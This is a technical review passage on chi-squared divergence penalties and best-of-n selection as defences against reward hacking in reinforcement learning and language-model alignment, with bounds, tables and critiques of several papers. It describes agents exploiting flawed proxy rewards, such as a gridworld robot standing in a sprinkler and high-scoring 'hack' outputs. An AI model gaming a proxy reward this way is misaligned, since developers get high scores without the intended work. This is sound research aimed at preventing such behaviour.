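The derivation requires finite variances but not independence, so the bound still holds when large errors occur mostly on bad outputs. χPO's guarantee uses the same inequality with the mean squared error in place of the correlation.

If D = 1, the bound subtracts 0.87 standard deviations from the proxy gain when r = 0.5 and 0.44 when r = 0.9. The proxy gain cannot exceed √D, which is 1 here.

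| Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.5 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | −0.53 | 0.18 |

The division by r might suggest that a weaker proxy guarantees more, but the bound always rises with r because Gu is at most √D. (The paper's main text has this direction reversed.)

Maximizing the bound is the same as maximizing Eπ[U] − β√D with β = σU√(1 − r²). The square root changes how quickly the penalty grows, but at any given divergence the best policy is still the one with the highest proxy gain. So if w can be chosen freely, the optimal weights are again linear above a threshold.

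Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the exact worst case, which is the lowest true gain consistent with a given correlation. A short way to get it is to split the true reward instead, as v = r·u + e′. Only the part of w that is uncorrelated with u can shift the average of e′, and the mean square of that part is D − Gu². So

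Gv ≥ r·Gu − √(1 − r²) · √(D − Gu²).

Both bounds are positive exactly when Gu exceeds √((1 − r²)D). The exact version gives a larger guarantee but certifies no additional policies as safe.

The next table applies both bounds to the chi-squared policy in the earlier example with Pareto errors of index 3, where the correlation is 0.76.

| β | True gain | Bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
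|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | −12.6 | −11.1 |

At β = 2, the coverage-based bound discussed earlier allowed true reward to fall by 0.16, so using the correlation improves the bound. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is highest near β = 0.5, where the true gain is almost at its peak. A developer who knew only the correlation could therefore have found a good penalty strength in this example. At β = 0.01 the bound is useless, because it allows a fall of 12.6 when true reward can fall by at most 1.

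A small divergence does not ensure a positive bound either. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. In these environments, part of the proxy's variation comes from states the agent can't influence, which raises σU without giving the agent anything to gain. Differences in average score between prompts can have the same effect for a language model.

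### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Nobody can list every state in a realistic environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the new policy's state–action pairs from the reference policy's. If it sees equal numbers of both and learns perfectly, its output d equals log w. The average of exp(d) − 1 over the new policy's pairs then estimates D. PPO then maximizes the adjusted reward

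U − (β/√D) · exp(d),

and training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

The exponential makes the estimate sensitive to errors in d, because an error of 1 changes the density ratio by a factor of 2.7. Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty on each pair and dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating D. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect.

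Dropping the top 1% can hide the behavior a chi-squared penalty is supposed to catch. For example, a policy that spends 0.5% of its time in states it has made a million times more likely has a D of about 5,000, but the trimmed estimate would leave those states out.

Liu and colleagues found that the original discriminator was also undertrained, so policies still visited pairs the reference policy never reached. In the traffic simulation, more training cut the time spent on such pairs from 0.038% to 0.018%. The extra training raised true reward in the pandemic and glucose environments described below but lowered it in the traffic simulation and the gridworld.

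### Results in control tasks and language-model training

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, including the traffic simulation. In a pandemic simulation, the agent set lockdown levels, and the proxy reward ignored the political consequences. In a diabetes simulation, the agent gave patients insulin, and the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin. In a small gridworld, a robot watered tomatoes but could earn extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. In the last environment, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward.

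The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. The occupancy penalties use state–action pairs.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
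| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action | Same as action |

In the glucose environment, penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a far larger difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. Chi-squared had a large advantage over KL only in the gridworld. In the pandemic environment, when the penalty used states alone, KL did slightly better than chi-squared (−10.24 versus −10.68). Agents trained with any of these penalties missed most of the possible gain there, since an agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65.

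Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer usually can't see. It therefore matters how wide a range of strengths works. In the language-model test, chi-squared beat the reference policy at all five tested strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. In the glucose environment, both occupancy penalties worked over about a fivefold range.

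GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained language models' responses with the reference policy's. The chi-squared models won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons, with a median of 52.8%. The KL models had a median of 51.5%, but one won only 11.9%.

However, the KL baseline in this test may not have penalized the intended KL divergence. For each sampled response, Laidlaw and colleagues added log w + 1/w − 1 to the training loss for KL, and w + 1/w − 2 for chi-squared. These terms average to the correct divergences. But if the code differentiates them with the samples held fixed, as is usual for a loss term, the average gradient is that of forward KL for the first term and forward KL plus chi-squared for the second. The test would then show that adding chi-squared to forward KL helps, which is less surprising because forward KL does little to restrain rare outputs.

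### Whether a suitable strength exists

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize the exact worst-case gain. In all five environments, the trained policies earned more true reward than the reference policy, but their worst-case gain was negative, ranging from −0.1 standard deviations for the language model to −268 in the traffic simulation. The bound therefore never certified the improvement. The reference policy scores exactly zero on this objective, so the trained policies did worse on it than if they had not been trained at all. Compared with the original method's policies, they earned more true reward in the pandemic and glucose environments and less in the other three.

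Knowing more about the true reward can make the guarantee positive. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the proxy's own features, with no negative weights, policies trained under that assumption had worst-case gains of 0.20 in the traffic simulation and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. But when they evaluated the same policies with the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, these gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

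The correlation r is usually unknown, and neither group offers a principled way to choose it without true labels. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling a sample of reference behavior with true rewards and using the lower end of a confidence interval for r. This could take many labels if the errors are heavy-tailed. In the Pareto example, the errors have an infinite fourth moment, so the measured correlation would vary widely between samples.

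A wrong guess for r can greatly reduce the true reward. In the gridworld, Liu and colleagues' method reached a true reward of 8.24 with r = 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.37 with r = 0.9, far below the reference policy's 5.96. A training problem probably caused the failure at 0.1, because a low r strengthens the penalty and should keep the policy near the reference. Their rerun of the original method raises similar doubts. At a strength of 0.05, it earned 0.46 in the gridworld, where Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 7.99, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

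Sometimes no penalty strength β makes a good policy score higher than both the reference and a hacking policy. Suppose the good policy has a proxy gain of 2 at √D = 4, and the hacking policy has a proxy gain of 5 at √D = 6. The good policy scores higher than the reference only if β is below 0.5, and higher than the hacking policy only if β is above 1.5. This can happen whenever legitimate improvement requires the agent to visit unfamiliar states.

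Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens in four gridworlds. They trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy that maximized true reward, ten times each, and looked for a strength that ranked the last one highest. With policies that usually took the best-looking action, the square root of chi-squared had such a strength in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs, depending on the gridworld, compared with 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% for KL. With policies that chose actions more randomly, a suitable strength existed in every run in one gridworld and in no run in the other three, under both penalties. (An inequality in their appendix points the wrong way, probably because of a misprint.)

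The test compares only three fixed policies, so a penalized agent might still find a fourth that improves true reward without hacking. The tomato-watering results from Laidlaw and colleagues suggest this is possible. Their chi-squared agent earned 9.17, compared with 8.54 for an agent trained directly on the true reward. In a similar tomato-watering gridworld, however, Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable strength for the chi-squared penalty in at most 30% of runs.

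## Chi-squared regularization at inference time

The chi-squared methods described so far all train a policy. For a language model that answers a single prompt, one can skip training and choose among the reference policy's outputs so that the chosen output follows the chi-squared-optimal policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose an algorithm for this, InferenceTimePessimism. Like best-of-n, it needs only samples and their proxy scores, but a separate parameter, β, controls how strongly it optimizes the proxy, instead of n.

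### The algorithm

The chi-squared policy has weights w = (U − λ)₊/β, so only the threshold λ is unknown. The algorithm estimates it from samples:

1. Draw n outputs from π0 and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average of (U − λ)₊ over these outputs equals β.
3. Draw outputs from π0 one at a time and accept each with probability (U − λ)₊/(Rmax − λ), where Rmax is the highest possible score. Return the first output accepted.
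4. If n draws pass without an acceptance, return one more draw from π0.

Step 3 is rejection sampling. It accepts an output with probability equal to its weight divided by M = (Rmax − λ)/β, the largest weight any output could have, so accepted outputs appear in proportion to their weights.

As an example of step 2, suppose five outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and β = 0.2. If all five kept some weight, the average score minus λ would have to equal β, which gives λ = 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34. The lowest score, 0.2, is below 0.34, so that output's weight must be zero. The other four make up 0.8 of the sample and contribute 0.5 to the average score. Solving 0.5 − 0.8λ = 0.2 gives λ = 0.375, which is below all four scores, so the search ends. With more outputs, one keeps dropping the lowest score and solving for λ again until λ is below all the remaining scores.

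| Score | Weight w | Share of probability | Acceptance probability (Rmax = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 2.5% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1.625 | 32.5% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 2.625 | 52.5% | 84% |

Best-of-5 would always return the output that scores 0.9. The chi-squared weights do the same once β is 0.04 or less. The estimated weights average to 1 over n samples, so none can exceed n. A small β therefore has its intended effect only if n is large.

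### Why a moderate number of samples is enough

Since the weights average to 1 under π0, step 3 accepts a random reference output with probability 1/M, and n draws all fail with probability about exp(−n/M). If scores are nonnegative, M is at most 1 + Rmax/β, the same limit as in χPO. With Rmax = 1 and β = 0.05, M is at most 21, and the chance that 145 draws all fail is below 0.1%. Estimating λ takes a similar number of samples, because the relative error of the average in step 2 is at most about √(M/n).

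Rejection sampling from the KL-optimal policy can require exponentially many draws, because its density ratios can approach exp(Rmax/β), or 485 million at β = 0.05. (Huang and colleagues write this as a lower limit on the largest ratio, but it is an upper limit that the ratio approaches only when high scores are extremely rare.)

Part of the reduction in draws comes from comparing the two penalties at the same β. In the earlier example, where one output in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0, the KL policy returns the rare output 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. That takes about a million draws, since no method can return an output it has not sampled. The chi-squared policy needs at most 21 draws because it almost never returns the rare output. Returning it as often as the KL policy does would take about a million draws under either penalty.

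### Regret guarantees

Earlier work found best-of-n almost optimal in the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. But Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that its effectiveness depends on the proxy's quality. Huang and colleagues measure that quality by ε, the proxy's root-mean-square error on reference outputs. They bound the regret against a comparison policy π′ whose coverage coefficient is C.

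No method can guarantee a regret much below ε√C, however many samples it draws. Suppose the reference outputs fall into C equally likely groups and the reward model gives every output the same score. The true reward equals that score except in one group, where it is higher by ε√C. The reward model's mean squared error is then (1/C) · ε²C = ε². Any method picks from at least one group no more than 1/C of the time. If that group has the higher reward, the method loses at least (1 − 1/C) · ε√C compared with a policy that always picks from it.

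Best-of-n has two sources of regret. Its density ratio is at most n, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error to ε√n, which grows with n. It may also fail to draw outputs as good as those of π′. At most a fraction C/n of that policy's outputs are more than n times as likely as under π0, and n draws would probably miss these. For Rmax = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is

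C/n + ε√n.

The best n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of C^(1/3) · ε^(2/3). If the density ratio of π′ is at most K, the first term shrinks exponentially once n passes K, and a well-chosen n reduces the regret to about ε√K.

InferenceTimePessimism has the same bound as χPO, ε√C + βC + ε²/β. With β = ε/√C, this bound is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. The next table compares the guarantees, using C = 10 and ε = 0.01 as an example.

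| Method | Regret at best setting | Samples needed | Example: regret | Example: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any method | ε√C | At least 1/ε | 0.03 | 100 |
| Best-of-n | C^(1/3) · ε^(2/3) | (C/ε)^(2/3) | 0.10 | 100 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | ε√C | √C/ε | 0.03 | 316 |

The chi-squared guarantee holds for every n above a threshold that depends on β. Performance can still decline as n grows if the method starts out better than its guarantee, but it cannot fall below the guaranteed level. The regret bound for best-of-n grows without limit, and Huang and colleagues construct problems on which the regret itself grows like ε√n. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) also proves a lower bound for best-of-n, in a setting where a method may submit several answers. With a fixed reward error, the regret settles at a constant above zero as n grows.

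Huang and colleagues also prove that for every n, there is a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of order ε^(2/3). Because the problem can depend on n, the theorem shows only that choosing n from C and ε alone cannot guarantee a better power than 2/3. It leaves open whether best-of-n could do better if someone chose n by measuring true reward on the task itself.

### Results on math and science questions

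Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, harder problems from MATH, and college math and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly selected from random subsets of 8,192. The reward models ranged from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, which is based on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single reference response, first for chi-squared selection and then for best-of-8,192. The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points on GSM8K and 4 to 12 on the other tasks shown.

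| Language model and task | OASST | Gemma reward model | Llama reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
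| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.3 / −1.7 | 14.6 / 12.7 | 35.0 / 37.4 | 24.6 / 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.3 / −20.1 | 46.2 / 47.5 | 129.6 / 133.1 | 91.4 / 102.1 |

The experiment covered 44 combinations of language model, task and reward model. Chi-squared selection had the higher average in 28, best-of-8,192 had the higher average in 15, and they tied in one, though many of the differences are within the noise. The result depended mostly on the reward model: chi-squared selection was ahead in 20 of the 22 combinations that used the two smallest reward models, while best-of-8,192 was ahead in 14 of the 22 that used the two largest.

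The comparison favors chi-squared selection because the table uses its best β but keeps n at 8,192. When Huang and colleagues also tuned n, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to the tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong. The best policy then picks uniformly among correct answers, so its density ratio is the same for all of them. The largest ratio K therefore equals the average ratio C, which makes the guarantee for best-of-n as good as the one for the chi-squared method.

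On GSM8K with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 beat chi-squared selection by more than 10 points, even with a tuned β. As the five-output example shows, chi-squared selection becomes best-of-n when β is small enough, so a full search over β should have come close to best-of-n's score of 63.7. The search probably did not include small enough values.

With Mistral-7B, chi-squared selection overoptimized less than best-of-n across a range of β values, but avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning β. A test on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval 2 was too noisy to distinguish between the methods.

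Chi-squared selection also treats all outputs with the same score alike, even if one resembles the reward model's training data and another does not. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of outputs that look unlike that data. Hsu and colleagues keep the scores but adapt the weights to the tail of the score distribution, as a later section describes.

### The case for best-of-n

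Block, who co-developed the chi-squared method, later defended best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block note that in the earlier experiments, tuned best-of-n usually either had higher accuracy or needed fewer samples. They argue that the theoretical conclusion differed because the analysis measured the wrong things.

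They replace expected true reward with the win rate, the probability that an output has a higher true reward than a random reference output, with ties counting as half. They also replace squared error with the pairwise error η, the probability that U and V disagree about which of two reference outputs is better. A tie in only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. Doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not η or the output that best-of-n selects.

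They measure the distance between policies with the E_M divergence,

E_M(π) = E0[(w − M)₊],

which is an f-divergence with f(w) = (w − M)₊ for M of at least 1. It charges nothing for density ratios up to M, and above M it charges only for the excess. It equals the share of probability that one would have to move to bring every ratio down to M.

Up to constants and logarithms, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n loses at most

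nη + E_n(π′)

in win rate compared with π′. The cap on its density ratio means that best-of-n raises the rate of disagreements at most n-fold, which gives the first term. The second covers outputs of π′ that n draws would probably miss. Since E_n(π′) is at most C/n, choosing n near √(C/η) gives a regret of about √(Cη). (The paper writes this with the unhalved chi-squared divergence, which is C − 1.) They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that relies on samples and scores can improve on the smallest value of Mη + E_M(π′) over all M. Tuned best-of-n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

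The two papers reach different conclusions because a small squared error means that large errors in the proxy's scores are rare, while a small pairwise error does not. If the root-mean-square error is ε, the proxy can be wrong by h or more on at most a fraction ε²/h² of reference outputs. Chi-squared selection benefits from this because it raises an output's weight only in proportion to its score. Best-of-n cannot benefit because it uses only the ranking. A small pairwise error guarantees an accurate ranking but allows the scores to have any size, so a method that relies on their size can go wrong.

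### A penalty that charges only above a cap

Best-of-n still overoptimizes if n is too large, even when the measure is win rate. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose the policy that maximizes

Eπ[U] − Rmax · E_M(π).

Raising a density ratio beyond M incurs a penalty of Rmax per unit of probability, and moving probability between outputs can't gain more than that, so the optimal policy never needs to exceed M. The penalty therefore acts as a hard cap, and the solution is to pick at random from the top 1/M of reference outputs. This works only for bounded scores, because with unbounded scores the gain can eventually exceed the fixed penalty, as it can with the divergences weaker than KL.

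The sampling rule avoids that problem because it uses only ranks. It draws n outputs, keeps the top n/M, rounded up, and returns one of them at random. With M = 50 and n = 1,000, it picks one of the top 20. The rule is the same as best-of-n up to n = M, but beyond that, more samples only make the cutoff more accurate. Its regret in win rate is at most of order Mη + E_M(π′) + 1/n.

### The three-class counterexample

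Sriraman and Block state in Proposition 2 that the win-rate regret of chi-squared selection can exceed that of the top-1/M policy by an arbitrarily large factor, even at the best β. The proof uses three classes of output. The table gives these classes descriptive names and shows one set of numbers that satisfies the proof's conditions.

| Class | π0 | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
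| Ordinary | 95% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 4.99% | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hack | 0.01% | 1 | 0 |

The proxy ranks ordinary and good outputs correctly and is wrong only about the hack, so the pairwise error is 0.02%. But the hack scores 20 times as high as a good output. At β = 0.0026, the threshold is zero, so ordinary outputs get no weight and the hack gets 20 times the weight of a good output. A smaller β raises the threshold and favors the hack even more, while a larger β gives ordinary outputs weight again.

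| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Hack | Win rate | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95% | 5.0% | 0.01% | 50.0% | 0.525 |
| Chi-squared, best β | 0% | 96.1% | 3.9% | 93.7% | 0.961 |
| Best-of-108 (best n) | 0.4% | 98.5% | 1.1% | 96.3% | 0.987 |
| Top 5% (M = 20) | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 97.3% | 0.998 |

A policy that always gave a good output would have a win rate of 97.5%. The win rate is 3.8 points lower for chi-squared selection, 1.2 points lower for best-of-108 and 0.2 points lower for the top-5% policy. If good outputs scored 0.002 instead of 0.05, no β would raise chi-squared selection's win rate above the reference policy's 50%, but the results for best-of-n and the top-5% policy would stay the same.

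The paper's proof sketch suggests that a slight score advantage for the hack is enough, but the formal conditions require a large one. If good outputs scored 0.95, chi-squared selection would do almost as well as the top-5% policy.

### Whether score magnitudes mean anything

Chi-squared selection fails in the counterexample because of the scale of the scores. The choice of win rate as the goal does not explain the failure, since chi-squared selection also has the lowest expected true reward of the three selection methods. The proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.53, which is too large for the guarantee from Huang and colleagues to be useful. If we replace each score with its quantile among reference outputs, the best chi-squared policy returns the hack only 0.21% of the time, which almost matches the top-5% policy.

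In other cases, the guarantee based on squared error can be much more informative than the one based on pairwise error. Suppose half of all outputs have the maximum true reward, and the rest differ from one another by at most 0.005. If every score has a random error of plus or minus 0.01, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but the pairwise error is at least 6%. The bound from Sriraman and Block then exceeds 1 by the time n reaches 16, although most of the disagreements are between outputs of almost equal quality.

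The choice between the methods therefore depends partly on whether the size of a difference in score is meaningful. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and expected reward rank policies in the same order, and tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal by either measure. For open-ended writing, Sriraman and Block argue that people only compare outputs, so a numerical true reward may not exist. Comparisons can still carry information about the size of a difference, because under the Bradley–Terry model an output with a larger advantage wins more often. Sriraman and Block's win rate instead counts any advantage as a certain win.

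Win rate is a poor goal when losses vary greatly in size. A trading agent that does slightly better than the reference policy 97% of the time and goes bankrupt the other 3% has a win rate of 97%. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, any method can lose an arbitrarily large amount of expected true reward even when the pairwise error is small.

Their bounds also weaken when the opponent is not the reference policy, as in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval that compare a model's outputs with those of another model. The pairwise-error term is then multiplied by the largest density ratio between the opponent and π0, which could be very large if the opponent writes much better answers than π0.

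### Whether n can be tuned

Best-of-n is also optimal only if n is chosen well. This seems feasible with true labels from the same task, since Gui and colleagues chose limits on n using half of their data, and those limits also worked on the other half. Huang and colleagues object that the best n may be impossible to know in practice, especially for individual prompts.

A small change in the setup can greatly change the best n. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset and scored them with the Tulu reward model. Accuracy peaked at n = 64 when the reward model received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

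Chi-squared selection and the top-1/M rule remove the danger of drawing too many samples, but someone still has to choose β or M, and the best value depends on the same unknown errors. Sriraman and Block therefore expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever performance doesn't have to be maintained as n grows.

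## How chi-squared divergence grows with output length

The guarantees for χPO and chi-squared selection depend on the coverage coefficient, which averages w² over complete outputs. A language model writes an output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so small changes to many tokens' probabilities can multiply into a huge change in the probability of the whole output. The coverage coefficient can then be very large even when the KL divergence is modest.

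### Sums and products

The density ratio of an output with T tokens is the product of its tokens' ratios, w = w₁ · w₂ ⋯ w_T. Suppose first that the tokens are independent under both policies. KL is the average of log w under the new policy, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

KL = KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T.

The coverage coefficient is the average of a product of independent terms, which equals the product of their averages:

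E0[w²] = (1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) ⋯ (1 + d_T),

where d_t is the chi-squared divergence for token t without the factor of one half.

Suppose the reference policy chooses between two equally likely words at each of 1,000 positions, and the new policy picks the first word 55% of the time. The two words have density ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, so d is 0.01 and the KL divergence per token is 0.005. Over the whole output, the KL divergence is only 5.0, but the coverage coefficient is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000.

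In a real language model, each token depends on the prefix, meaning the tokens before it, so d_t varies from prefix to prefix. Averaging over the last token first gives

E0[w²] = E0[(w₁ ⋯ w_(T−1))² · (1 + d_T)].

Repeating this step for each earlier token gives a product again:

E0[w²] = (1 + d̄₁)(1 + d̄₂) ⋯ (1 + d̄_T).

Here d̄_t is the average of d_t over reference prefixes, each weighted in proportion to its squared density ratio. KL remains a sum, but weights each prefix by the density ratio, unsquared. Chi-squared therefore depends more than KL on what the policy does after the prefixes whose probability it has raised most. If d_t is at least 0.01 after every prefix, the coverage coefficient is still at least about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.

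### Budgets and guarantees for long outputs

Suppose we limit the coverage coefficient to 10. Over 1,000 tokens, d can then be at most 0.0023 per token, which lets the new policy pick the first word up to 52.4% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, d can be at most 0.00023, which lowers that maximum to 50.8%. The divergence allowed per token shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does under a fixed KL budget. To keep the per-token change constant as length grows, a KL budget has to grow only linearly, while a chi-squared budget has to grow exponentially.

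This makes it hard to choose one β for outputs of different lengths. The 55% policy has a chi-squared divergence of 0.85 for 100 tokens and about 10,500 for 1,000 tokens, while its KL divergence rises only tenfold. A β that allows the shift to 55% in short outputs would prevent it in long ones.

The coverage coefficient in χPO's guarantee has the same problem. Huang and colleagues show in an appendix that their theorem applies to token-by-token generation if one treats the whole output as a single action. Matching the 55% policy over 1,000 tokens then takes about 21,000 times as many comparisons as matching the reference policy, for the same regret. Over 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 10^43. Responses in their summarization experiment had at most 200 tokens, for which the factor would be only 7, so the experiment provides little evidence about long outputs.

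However, length alone does not make the coefficient large. If a policy changes only one decision, every other factor in the product is 1. Best-of-64 has a coverage coefficient of about 32 at any output length.

The coverage coefficient also depends on how a given amount of KL divergence is distributed. It is the average density ratio w under the new policy, so it is at least exp(KL), and it equals exp(KL) when all the new policy's outputs have the same density ratio. A policy that always takes an option with a reference probability of 1 in 150 has a KL divergence of 5.0 and a coverage coefficient of 150. Spreading the same KL divergence over 1,000 word choices raises the coefficient to 21,000, or roughly exp(2 · KL), because the density ratio then varies greatly from output to output.

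### Estimates that miss the important outputs

A typical output of the 55% policy has 550 first words and a density ratio of about 150. About half of the 21,000 comes from outputs with at least 599 first words, whose ratios are about 2.8 million or more. The 55% policy writes such an output about once in 1,000 draws, and the reference policy about once in five billion. Nine in ten batches of 100 outputs from the 55% policy contain none of these outputs, so the estimated penalty is usually far too low, but when one does appear, it dominates the estimate.

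The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when the sampler that generates the outputs is an older copy of the model, or a faster program that computes slightly different probabilities. Weighting each output by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the sampler can correct for the difference. The mean square of these weights is the coverage coefficient with the sampler in place of π0. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the whole-output gradient as usually intractable because of this variance and the huge numerical range of the probabilities.

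*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) simulated the effect on training. The policy initially produced the best outputs about 60% of the time, but the sampler did so only about three times in 100,000. With correctly weighted samples, more than 80% of training runs failed to reach a reward of 0.9 when the batch size was 16, and 5.5% failed when it was 256. Every run that sampled from the policy itself succeeded, although the expected update was the same.

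One proposed algorithm for reducing the variance of importance-weighted estimates generates a batch of outputs in parallel, one token at a time. When the weights become too uneven, it copies partial outputs with large weights, drops some with small ones, and resets the weights. Under certain stability assumptions, the variance then adds up over tokens instead of multiplying. This improves the estimates but doesn't change the divergence between the two policies.

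### Numerical clipping

The extra w in χPO's link function can also cause numerical problems. DPO needs only log w, which is a sum over tokens, but χPO has to exponentiate that sum. In single precision, the result overflows when log w exceeds about 88.7. A 200-token response reaches that limit when its tokens contribute an average of 0.44 each to log w, while a 10,000-token response reaches it at an average of only 0.009.

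The code used by Huang and colleagues therefore computes the first term of their link function, w^(p − 1), as

exp(clip[(p − 1) log w]),

where the clip keeps its argument between −88 and 20. They report that the exponential underflowed when log w was very negative, and that the upper limit reduced instability. At p = 2, the upper limit takes effect at a density ratio of about 485 million. Above that, the first term is constant and contributes no gradient, so only the KL term still responds to changes in w.

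The upper limit should not affect the exact optimum, because density ratios there are at most 1 + Rmax/β, which is 201 for β = 0.005 and Rmax = 1. It could affect training if the policy moves far beyond the optimum. With p = 1.25, as in most of their runs, the limit takes effect only at a ratio of about 5 × 10^34.

The training library verl has a similar safeguard. According to its *Rollout Correction* guide, verl keeps the weights for both single tokens and whole outputs between exp(−20) and exp(20). In Kim and Barke's preliminary experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, weights often reached the upper limit.

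### Alternatives to a whole-output penalty

The next table compares several measures on three policies with 1,000-token outputs. The first is the 55% policy. The other two always include a hack that the reference policy produces once in a million outputs. The hack is a single token for one policy and a six-token phrase for the other, with each token in the phrase having a reference probability of 10% given the previous ones. The geometric mean is w^(1/T), the average ratio per token. Both chi-squared columns include the factor of one half.

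| Change | KL | Chi-squared, whole output | Chi-squared, summed over tokens | Rényi, order 2 | Typical geometric mean | Outputs with w of at least 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% policy | 5.0 | 10,500 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 1.005 | 0.3% |
| One-token hack | 13.8 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 13.8 | 1.014 | 100% |
| Six-token hack | 13.8 | 500,000 | 27 | 13.8 | 1.014 | 100% |

**Penalizing each token.** Adding up the chi-squared divergences of individual tokens avoids exponential growth. Whether this is safe depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose that tokens are independent and that the error X is a sum of separate errors for each token, with mean zero and standard deviation ε under π0. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each token limits the new policy's average error to

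ε · √(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T).

For the 55% policy, this is 3.2ε, while the whole-output bound, ε√C, is 145ε. If errors accumulate token by token, as they might when a reward model slightly overrates formal wording, the whole-output penalty is far stricter than necessary.

A per-token penalty does not give this protection if the error depends on a combination of tokens. The six-token hack is as rare as the one-token hack and may be just as overrated, but its per-token penalty is about 18,000 times smaller.

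Weighting training samples token by token has a related weakness because it corrects the probability of each token given its prefix, but not how often each prefix occurs (*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The resulting bias can grow with the square of the output length (Li, *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, 2025).

The Rényi divergence of order 2, log E0[w²], adds over independent tokens, and for many small changes it is about twice the KL divergence. Limiting it is equivalent to limiting chi-squared, but a penalty on it becomes weaker relative to a chi-squared penalty as the policy moves away from the reference. When the coverage coefficient is C, a Rényi penalty of strength β has the same marginal effect as a chi-squared penalty of strength 2β/C. At C = 21,000, that strength is about β/10,000.

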